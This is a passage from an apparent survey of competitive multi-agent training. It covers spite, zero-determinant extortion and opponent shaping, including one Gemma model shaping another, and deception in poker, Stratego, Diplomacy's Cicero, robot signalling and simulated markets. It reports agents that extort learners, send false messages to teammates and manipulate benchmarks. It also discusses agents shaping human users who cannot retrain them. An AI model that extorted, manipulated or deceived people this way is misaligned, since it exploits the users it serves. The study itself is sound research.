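Many training schemes fall between these two cases. The racing drones earned more for passing a gate in the lead, so part of their reward depended on their position. Population-based training compares agents even when each learns only from its own score, and whether it rewards spite can depend on which agents are compared. If selection among the thirty capture-the-flag agents had acted on individual points instead of wins, then by Schaffer's criterion, harming one rival would have improved an agent's chances only if the rival lost more than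 29 times as many points as the agent gave up. But if the program had compared each agent with the opponent it had just played, it would have been close to Morgan and Steiglitz's model, and the size of the population would have done little to discourage spite.

### Whether the effect lasts

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) suggests that competitive training could produce aggression, vengefulness and spite, much as evolution may have done in people. It mentions two pressures, selection on performance relative to others and conflict over limited resources. It also asks whether agents rewarded on relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded on absolute performance, and whether such effects persist after further training or in tasks unlike the original ones. It describes these questions as "largely unanswered".

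Behaviour inside the training game is fairly clear in theory. When agents are rewarded for their payoff relative to rivals, an act that lowers an agent's own score can still be rewarded if it lowers its rivals' scores more. Theory is much less informative about agents' dispositions. The replicator equation describes which strategies spread under a given selection rule, but not what a neural network does after that rule changes.

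No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested both questions directly, but two come close. *neuralFOMO* (2025) looked for envy in existing language models without training them to compete. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. This meets the informal definition of spite, but the model may have been retaliating, and a single exchange can't show what kind of training produced the behaviour.

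The other experiment tested whether learned cooperation persists. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), researchers trained a language model to cooperate in one game and then placed it, with no further training, in another where agents trade and compete for resources. Even when instructed to exploit others, 100 copies of the trained model completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for 100 copies of the original model given the same instructions. Competitive habits might carry over between games in the same way, but this model had already learned from human text, and the experiment did not test whether the effect would survive retraining for a different goal.

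A direct test would train two groups of identical agents in the same game, rewarding agents in the first group for their own scores and agents in the second for how far they outscore their opponents. Gathering would be suitable if apples were plentiful, because both groups would learn to attack if apples were scarce. Both groups would then play an unfamiliar game in which players lose points for harming each other and scores are not compared. After further training in which all agents are rewarded for their own scores, both groups would play the unfamiliar game again. If the second group still did more harm, training on relative payoff would have produced a disposition to harm others that outlasted the reward for it.

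## Extorting agents that are still learning

Besides removing a rival or lowering its score, an agent can teach it to give way by rewarding it for doing so, as long as the rival is still learning. This is a form of opponent shaping, which means acting to influence how another agent learns as well as how it plays now. The StarCraft league's exploiters had less use for it because they mostly faced fixed or slowly changing targets.

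Researchers usually study shaping in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players play many rounds. In the standard version, each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Because the game repeats, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy that does this, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

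### A fixed share of the gains

Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in the proof that one player can set to zero. An extortioner using one needs to remember only the last round. If s₁ is its average score and s₂ its opponent's, it enforces

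s₁ − 1 = χ(s₂ − 1),

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is the ratio between the two players' gains above that payoff. The table shows how an extortioner can enforce a ratio of 3.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Opponent's gain | Extortioner's gain − 3 × opponent's gain | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
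| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated. Over a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so the fourth column averages zero whatever the opponent does. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the opponent's.

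If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and resumes with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 a round, while the opponent earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner's gain above 1 is therefore 2.73, three times the opponent's 0.91. If the opponent cooperates at random half the time, the extortioner earns 2.56 and the opponent 1.52. If the opponent always defects, both earn 1. The opponent does best by always cooperating, even though this benefits the extortioner more.

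An opponent that adjusts its strategy only to raise its own score will therefore tend to give in. Press and Dyson simulated such opponents against an extortioner using a factor of 5. Every run ended with the extortioner at its maximum score of 3.94 and the opponent at 1.59, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, but the opponent's falls towards 1, so the opponent has less and less reason to cooperate.

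A victim that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will reduce its demand. Refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it.

Extortioners also do badly against each other. Once both defect, neither ever cooperates again, and each earns 1. This is why *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) disputes that they have a lasting evolutionary advantage. Extortioners never lose a match, but a population of them earns little, and more cooperative strategies can invade it. An agent trained only against copies of itself should therefore have little reason to keep extorting, since the strategy needs opponents that adapt.

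### Learning to extort

A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. After each episode, which lasts many rounds, it adjusts its policy to raise its own score. Two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other.

Three related methods train an agent to shape a naive learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, M-FOS. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified it into Shaper. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derived the third method. In all three, the shaping agent's reward covers a series of episodes, and the naive learner updates its policy between episodes. The shaping agent can therefore benefit from losing points early if this makes the learner more cooperative later.

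| Method | What the shaper observes | Span of its reward | Result against a naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Both players' policies in the previous episode | 100 episodes | Shaper −0.51, learner −2.14 |
| Shaper | Play in the current and earlier episodes | The whole series | Shaper −0.1, learner −2.8 |
| Learning-aware policy gradients | Play in the current and earlier episodes | The whole series | The learner first cooperates more, then the shaper exploits it |

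In the first two rows, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The third method used the same payoffs with 2 added to each.

M-FOS learned to extort without being programmed to. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner scored −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. A strict zero-determinant extortioner cannot push its opponent below −2, but M-FOS did so by exploiting the learner's small steps, which never reached the best response in time. Lu and colleagues then tested M-FOS against an opponent that received each new policy in advance and calculated an almost perfect response. M-FOS still scored −0.71, with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion.

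Reading an opponent's policy directly is unrealistic outside such small games. Shaper instead observes only play, using a network that keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Khan and colleagues tested it against newly initialised learners, so its success shows that it can shape beginners, at least within one game. They also tested it with a learner that stopped learning after two episodes, which had never happened in training. Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen policy, for example by defecting against a learner that had become cooperative.

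Some apparent shaping has a simpler explanation. In a game about collecting coins, trained shapers picked up the coins before a beginner could reach them, so the beginner had little chance to learn. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that the other player can still learn against a competent opponent.

Shaping also depends on giving enough weight to the future. A naive learner typically averages over many parallel games before it updates, so one action in one game barely changes what it learns. Meulemans and colleagues compensate by adding up these small effects across all the games. When they trained the same kind of network with the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to the current episode, it defected from the start and earned less.

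A shaper doesn't always leave its opponent worse off. In a gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins that determine how they play when they meet. Shaper took most of the coins early on, especially the defect coins, so the learner was left with mostly cooperate coins and learned to prefer them. Shaper earned 22.44 per episode and the learner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners trained together.

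### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape how another learned. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and chose each move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive learner saw the rules and the last round's moves, and updated its network after each episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes, and updated only after five episodes, using its total reward across all five.

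Three of the games were exploitative. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other gets nothing. In matching pennies, which is zero-sum, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, a player who goes straight while the other swerves earns 3 and the other earns 1, but both lose 5 if neither swerves. The other two games tested cooperation. In the stag hunt, players earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing, so hunting hares is safer. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper earns 6 instead of 3 when both players cooperate.

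| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a higher reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper's 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma is more than zero-determinant extortion could earn, which is less than 3.67 with these payoffs. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until it was taking almost all of the payoff. The learner could have earned 1 a round by always defecting. The scores come from games played after training, so they do not show whether the learner would eventually have recovered.

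A control experiment ruled out the extra information as the explanation. When one of two naive learners received a count of the outcomes so far in the episode, both still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper's results also held up when the learner started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. But Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each of these opponents, so the experiment is stronger evidence that shaping works against a language model than that a model can learn it as a general skill.

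The cooperative results are less surprising. In the stag hunt, the shaper and the learner both do best by hunting together, so the shaper only has to solve a coordination problem. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave the shaper a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator, so it had no incentive to exploit a cooperator and used its influence to get the learner to cooperate. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs. That shifted the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects, so it did not produce a fair outcome either.

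These were small models playing games with two possible moves. Agents that can talk could make promises or threats, which might strengthen shaping or make it easier to detect.

### When both players shape

Meulemans and colleagues also trained two agents to extort naive learners and then let them train against each other. Both became cooperative. An extortionate policy rewards its opponent for cooperating more, even when the opponent is another extortioner. Each agent can therefore raise its own score by cooperating more, so both move away from mutual defection.

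This route to cooperation needs naive learners to get started. A group of only agents trained to account for others' learning remained stuck in mutual defection, because no agent could see how its actions changed what another learned. In a mixed group, even agents that began by always defecting came to cooperate. They gained more from extorting the naive learners than from defecting, and then more from cooperating with each other than from extortion. Lu and colleagues also reached cooperation by starting M-FOS against naive learners and gradually replacing them with copies of itself. The copies mostly settled on tit-for-tat and scored −1.01 each, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation.

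Two agents that each account for the other's learning can still both do badly. LOLA, a method from 2018, calculates how an agent's policy would change a naive opponent's next updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few updates ahead, because the simulated opponent still resembles the real one. When they look many updates ahead, they shape a simulated opponent that has moved far from the real one, and both score low because each is trying to extort the other. In a version of chicken where each player scores −100 in a crash, Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, with each going straight to force the other to swerve.

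Advantage Alignment, a more recent method, puts reciprocity into the learning rule and works with more than two agents. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes it, agent i learns from the modified quantity

Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t),

where j runs over the other agents and k over the earlier steps. The advantage Aᵢ(t) measures how much better the actions at step t are for agent i than its average prospects, and β sets the strength of the shaping term. If earlier steps went well for the agent, the sum in brackets is positive and training strengthens actions that benefit the others. If they went badly, it strengthens actions that hurt them. The brackets contain only the agent's own past advantages, so the rule does not single out whoever caused the loss.

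The newest result suggests that cooperation does not require a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks that read the history of the current game and can adapt to it without changing their weights, as language models do with a prompt. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, and had to infer from 100 rounds of play which kind of opponent it faced. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training algorithms.

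Weis and colleagues broke the process into stages to find out why. An agent trained against varied fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and move towards the best response within a single game. Because it adapted this way, a new agent trained against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation within games, and changes to their weights reinforced the shift. An agent in the mixed pool therefore adapts quickly within a game, like a naive learner, while slowly learning across games how to shape others.

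Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when they told agents whom they were facing. In both cases, agents no longer had to infer their opponent's strategy during play, so they had less need for the adaptability that lets another agent influence them. Even with a suitable history, some pairs of extortioners under the more standard of the two algorithms moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. The experiments used only the prisoner's dilemma, so it remains open whether large language models trained among varied partners would develop the same way.

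### People as the other player

Mutual shaping produces selective cooperation, so it does not turn a competitor into an assistant. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with other shapers but extorted naive learners, and had to tell the two apart by how they played. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected once they recognised that an opponent was playing a fixed strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, did not reciprocate. An agent like this would treat people well only as far as their behaviour made doing so worthwhile.

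People do resist extortion to some extent. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. The strongest extortioner enforced the same ratio of 3 as in the example above. Extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but generous programs, which let their partners come out ahead, earned over 18% more than extortionate ones. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous programs, although the financial incentive to cooperate was similar. People could punish an extortioner by cooperating less, but they lost money too. Cooperating 10% less often against the strongest extortioner cost the person about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

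People resist extortion less under conditions that resemble dealing with an AI system. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew that their opponent was a computer program and played long enough to learn its behaviour. They eventually cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average payoff than they would have got from mutual cooperation.

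Power affects extortion between people too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players who behaved extortionately earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, while their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 to 16.1. The players chose how to behave, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people's attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. Rewarding relative success may make extortion harder to stop. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners held out against their partners' attempts to discipline them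 when being more competitive earned a bonus.

*Outlearning extortioners* proposes that a player can foster fairness with an "unbending" strategy, one that does not give in to extortion. This works only if the extortioner is still learning. A person who refuses to cooperate with an agent whose policy is fixed cannot change that policy, like the victim in Press and Dyson whose extortioner has stopped adjusting its strategy. Even if the developer keeps training the agent on its conversations, one user among millions has almost no influence on the next update, whereas the agent can influence that user in every conversation. People can stop using the agent or press its developer to retrain it, but none of these games includes those options. An agent trained to shape others has therefore practised against opponents with fewer ways to resist than people have. Its designer also cannot count on individual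 users to exert the pressure that made shapers cooperate with each other.

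## Deception when information is hidden

Deception depends on something the other player cannot see, such as a card, the rank of a piece or a plan for the next move, whereas extortion can succeed even when the victim understands exactly what the extortioner is doing. Games that hide such things often reward agents for misleading one another, and in some, a player who never misleads the others earns less than it could.

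### Bluffing as the correct solution

The last bet of a poker hand is the simplest example. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and knows which it is. The bettor can check or bet 10 chips. After a check, both players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 10 chips.

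Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs, meaning bets with a losing hand. Calling wins 20 chips against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 10 against a winning hand, so on average the caller gains

20q − 10(1 − q) = 30q − 10.

The opponent does equally well by calling or folding when one third of the bettor's bets are bluffs. If the bettor bluffs less than that, the opponent should always fold, and if the bettor bluffs more, the opponent should always call. When winning and losing hands are equally common, the bettor reaches one third by betting all the winning hands and half of the losing ones.

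| What the bettor does with losing hands | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never bets | Folds to every bet | 5 |
| Bets half of them | Calling and folding are equally good | 7.5 |
| Bets all of them | Calls every bet | 5 |

At equilibrium, the opponent calls half the time, so a bluff wins 10 chips as often as it loses 10 and earns nothing on average. The bettor profits because the opponent now sometimes calls when the bettor has a winning hand.

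Bluffing can work even when the opponent is wrong only about the cards. The opponent can know the bettor's policy exactly, correctly believe that a given bet has a one-in-three chance of being a bluff, and still have no better reply. The bettor doesn't need to want to deceive, either, since a program that looked up the right bluffing frequency and used a random number to decide when to bluff would play perfectly.

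When a player bets b times the pot, a share b/(1 + 2b) of those bets should be bluffs, which is one in four for a bet of half the pot. The solution to Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single bet of half the pot, has this ratio. If the first player checks, the second player should always bet with the king and bet a third of the time with the jack, so a quarter of those bets are bluffs. The first player has many equally good strategies, including one that never bluffs, but the second player has only this one.

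### Three grades of deception

*Learning to Bluff* (2007) is an early report of card-playing agents that began bluffing without prompting. It describes two views of bluffing, one that it is purely psychological and the other that it is a statistical act like any other move. Both can be right about different players, so it helps to distinguish three grades of deception by what each requires the agent to do.

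| Grade | What the agent does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Makes the same move in different hidden situations, so that the move gives little away | How often the agent makes each move in each situation |
| False signalling | Sends a signal that others read one way when the facts are otherwise | Others act on the signal and do worse as a result |
| Belief modelling | Estimates what another agent believes and acts to change that belief | The agent adapts its signals to what the other agent has seen, including in unfamiliar situations |

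Mixing and false signalling can be mere tactics, whereas belief modelling is a general skill, but none of the three establishes a lasting motive to mislead. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, makes a similar distinction. It observes that behaviour that functions to deceive can arise in very simple systems, and argues that researchers should compare how complex or context-independent the deception is instead of asking only whether it occurs.

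### Poker agents

Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, looked for bluffing in two agents that learn in very different ways. One, a deep Q-network, estimates from experience how much each action will earn. The other uses counterfactual regret minimisation, which goes through the possible continuations of a game and shifts towards actions that would have done better. Leduc Hold'em is a small form of poker with two rounds of betting, in which each player has one private card and both share one public card. The agents played 100,000 games against each other while learning and another 100,000 afterwards.

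Začiragić and colleagues first counted any raise with an unpaired card below a ten as a bluff, and counted the bluff as successful if the opponent folded immediately. Both agents bluffed often. The regret-minimising agent bluffed more, but the two had similar success rates. The researchers concluded that bluffing arises from the game rather than the algorithm.

The count may include ordinary bets on decent hands, because a nine beats a randomly drawn card more often than not. The researchers therefore also used a stricter test, which counted a raise as a bluff only if the hand was weaker than those the agent usually made that raise with, and if raising earned more than checking or calling. The stricter test found fewer bluffs, but still many by both agents. This is good evidence of mixing, but not of equilibrium play, which the agents had not trained long enough to reach.

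An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy can ignore who its opponent is. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent, trained by league self-play, that uses the record of earlier hands to adjust to an opponent's mistakes. Such an agent could learn to bluff more against someone who folds too readily. This is only a limited step towards modelling beliefs, because an agent can predict that a player will fold without estimating what the player thinks.

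### DeepNash in Stratego

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Both players then see the two ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the 10, the strongest piece, if it attacks first.

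In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called DeepNash by self-play, without data from human games. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and took third place in the platform's rankings.

To avoid the cycling of plain self-play, DeepNash trains on an altered reward. If r is the agent's ordinary reward for an action, π the probability with which it takes that action, and π_ref the probability under a reference policy, it receives

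r − η log(π/π_ref) + η log(π′/π′_ref),

where π′ and π′_ref are the same quantities for the opponent's action and η sets the strength of the change. With η at 0.2, taking an action twice as often as the reference policy does costs the agent about 0.14. This penalty damps the cycling until the policies settle. The settled policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple zero-sum games, the sequence provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. Nothing in the reward mentions deception.

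DeepNash nevertheless learned to conceal the identities of its pieces. In one match it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but did not consider the move, probably because this would have revealed the 9. In another match, which it won, it had lost a 7 and an 8 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because most of the opponent's strong pieces had been revealed while its own remained hidden.

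DeepNash also bluffed by making weak pieces look strong and strong pieces look weak. In one game, it chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a 2, as a player holding the 10 might. The human opponent tried to capture the supposed 10 with the Spy and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that the opponent took for a bluff by a weaker piece, so the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

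These moves work as false signals, because people misread them and lost pieces. But the policy behind them may only be mixing its moves. If both Scouts and 10s sometimes chase, an opponent will sometimes guess wrong, just as a poker player sometimes calls against a better hand. Perolat and colleagues note that they use words such as "deception" because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. DeepNash has no explicit model of its opponent, but its input includes the ranks that each of its own pieces could still have based on public information, which is roughly what an opponent could work out. The network may use this to represent the opponent's beliefs, but winning games does not show whether it does.

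### False messages on a shared channel

In poker and Stratego, agents mislead through their moves. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) let agents send each other messages. They first trained teams to cooperate on a grid, where each agent saw only its surroundings and shared what it knew with its neighbours. In two tasks, six agents had to cover all the free squares in an area, and only the first agent to reach a square was rewarded for it. In the third, sixteen agents had to reach separate goals without occupying the same square.

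The researchers then replaced one team member with a self-interested agent that learned only from its own reward, while the other agents' policies stayed fixed. Finally, they let the team retrain. The table gives average returns per agent.

| Task | Self-interested agent, unable to send messages | Self-interested agent, sending messages | The same agent after the team retrains | Team members receiving its messages | Team members after retraining |
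|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering an area | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Covering one half of a divided area | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The self-interested agent's return was 112% to 229% higher when it could send messages. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct observations from the cooperative agents' messages. When they used this network to decode the self-interested agent's messages, the contents were false. For example, the messages misreported which squares the agent had covered. They also gave the other agents false estimates of how much of the area was covered, which suggests that the self-interested agent wasn't just using a different code.

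This is a clear case of false signalling. The agent was not rewarded for harming the team, but its reward did not depend on how the team did. Unlike most deceivers, it could find out in training exactly which messages would move the other agents where it wanted, because the learning rule traced each message's effect through their networks to their actions. It therefore did not have to model their beliefs itself.

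### Robots that hide their food

Evolution can produce false signals in even simpler agents. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. Robots could also emit blue light without losing points. Only eight of the ten could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place.

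Each robot's controller was a network with just 30 connections, whose strengths evolved over 500 generations. When the researchers put unrelated robots together and bred from the best individuals, the robots evolved to emit light far from the food, though most populations were still drawn towards light. These groups did worse than groups without lights. Useful signals evolved in the other treatments, where group members were genetically identical or the researchers bred from the best groups. The evolved controllers behaved the same way in physical robots.

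The robots' light probably became misleading only after it had accidentally signaled where food was. Robots that had learned to find food gathered around it, so even random flashing made the area near the food bluer. Other robots then evolved to approach blue light, which made it possible for a false signal to mislead them.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tracked this process in 20 separate populations of 1,000 robots. The information the light gave about food peaked at generation 16. As robots crowded round the food, selection favoured those that stayed dark there, and the information fell sharply over the next 30 generations, though it never reached zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time.

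Mitri and colleagues attribute the remaining information to a feedback between senders and receivers. As the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, so a robot loses less by shining near food. Selection for concealing the food therefore weakens as more robots conceal it. Mutation also kept reintroducing robots that shone near food, but reducing the mutation rate a hundredfold did not remove the information. Fewer robots signalled, but more robots found the food, so the total light there was still informative.

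A robot that keeps its lamp off is concealing information, and one that lights it elsewhere is sending a false signal. Neither behaviour involves modelling what other robots believe. Each robot sensed only the average amounts of red and blue in four directions, and its few connections linked those inputs directly to its motors and lamp.

### Markets

Traders can mislead one another through the orders they place. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied a simulated market whose trades determined a benchmark, a published figure that contracts elsewhere use as a reference price. One trader also held contracts whose value depended on the benchmark. If overpaying in the market costs such a trader $300 but raises the value of its contracts by $1,000, it gains $700 overall. The study tested both simple fixed strategies and strategies learned by deep reinforcement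 learning. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly more from the benchmark.

The manipulator's trades misled people outside the market who took the benchmark as a fair price, and anyone holding the opposite contracts lost money. The manipulator did not need to fool the other traders in the simulation, because they followed simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark.

Spoofing is more directly deceptive. A spoofer places orders it intends to cancel, so that other traders see demand that does not exist. The United States banned the practice in 2010. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) cites earlier work by Byrd in which a learning trader discovered spoofing unprompted. Some manipulation does not depend on a false belief. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo,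 2026) analyses a market in which manipulation can be profitable because trades move prices by a fixed formula. An agent can profit there by exploiting the formula, whether or not it misleads anyone.

### The dispute over Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. They can all see the board but not each other's plans. Meta described its Diplomacy agent, Cicero, in *Science* in 2022. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

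Cicero's makers tried to make it honest. A planning component, trained partly by self-play, chose its moves and predicted those of the other players. A language model trained on human games then wrote messages to fit the planned moves. It learned to do this from human messages that the makers had classified as truthful. The makers say that Cicero did not backstab intentionally, because its messages reflected what it planned at the time, and that if it broke a promise, its planner had since found a better move.

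Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception, using Cicero's game records. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany it was ready to attack. A change of plan is a poor explanation, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it made the promise. Park and colleagues also argued that breaking a promise whenever a better move turns up is misleading, even if the promise matched Cicero's plan at the time.

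Both sides are partly right. Cicero's makers did constrain what it said about its next moves, but nothing required the planner to choose moves that matched earlier promises, and the language model could still produce messages that did not fit the plan. England received a false signal regardless of the cause. The records are weaker evidence that Cicero modelled England's beliefs, because they do not show that it chose the promise for its effect on those beliefs.

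Cicero's deception is also hard to attribute to competition, because its language came from imitating people who play a game famous for betrayal, while self-play shaped its planning. When another player asked where it had been during a technical failure, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The lie had no obvious benefit in the game and sounds like something a person would type. A later section covers language models that learned deceptive sales talk from competition itself.

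### When deception pays

Hidden information is the most important factor in whether self-play selects for deception. In a two-player zero-sum game where players take turns and can see everything, such as Go, a player can choose the best move each time without needing to be unpredictable. Deception has little place there, though a player can still set traps in plain view, as in the ring attack on KataGo.

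False messages are worth sending only when the players have conflicting interests as well as hidden information. Blumenkamp and Prorok gave the self-interested agent a separate area, so that it no longer competed with the team for squares, and found that sending messages made no difference to performance.

Frequent meetings between the same players can make lying unprofitable. Suppose a lie gains an agent 5 points now but loses it 1 point in every later meeting, because the other player no longer trusts it. If each meeting has an 80% chance of leading to another, the agent can expect four more meetings and gains 1 point overall. At 90%, it can expect nine more and loses 4 points overall. The robots faced no such penalty because they could not recognise which robot had misled them. Repetition does not discourage equilibrium bluffing in the same way, because such bluffing remains profitable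 even against an opponent who knows the policy.

False signals also work only when receivers fail to detect or discount them. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, once the team could retrain, the self-interested agent earned less than it had without any messages, and the team recovered most of what it had lost. Robot receivers adapted more slowly. Where misleading light had evolved, their attraction to it declined over the last 200 generations but did not disappear. Retraining cannot help a team that meets a deceiver after the team's training has ended. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence for that case, in which the receivers reason about the sender's mind when judging its messages. If deceivers train against receivers that model beliefs, they have a reason to learn the same skill.

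## When competition produces cooperation and honesty

The robots that misled each other about food evolved useful signals instead when they were close relatives or when selection acted on whole groups. Competition can therefore reward honesty, depending on who competes with whom. Other conditions can also make cooperation the winning strategy for a selfish player, and learning agents have found it in several experiments.

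### Five reasons to cooperate

Suppose two players can each make a donation that takes 0.3 points from the donor and gives the other player 0.5. If both donate, each gains 0.2, but in a single round each does better by keeping its points. The table shows five ways to change this, where c is the number of points the donor loses and b is the number the recipient gains.

| Pressure | Donating pays if | In the example |
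|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | A point for the other player is worth more than c/b of a point to the donor | More than 0.6 |
| Repeated meetings | The chance of another round is greater than c/b | More than 60% |
| Reputation | The chance that a partner knows the player's record is greater than c/b | More than 60% |
| Choice of partner | A player that refuses to donate then spends more than c/(b − c) rounds without a partner | At least two rounds |
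| Punishment | The fine, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is greater than c | More than 0.3 |

The second row assumes a partner that donates until the player first refuses, then never again. If w is the chance of another round, a player that always donates earns (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A player that refuses earns b once, so donating is better when wb > c.

Designers can produce the first pressure by making agents share rewards. In a method that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, include in a suite of test games, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then learns from

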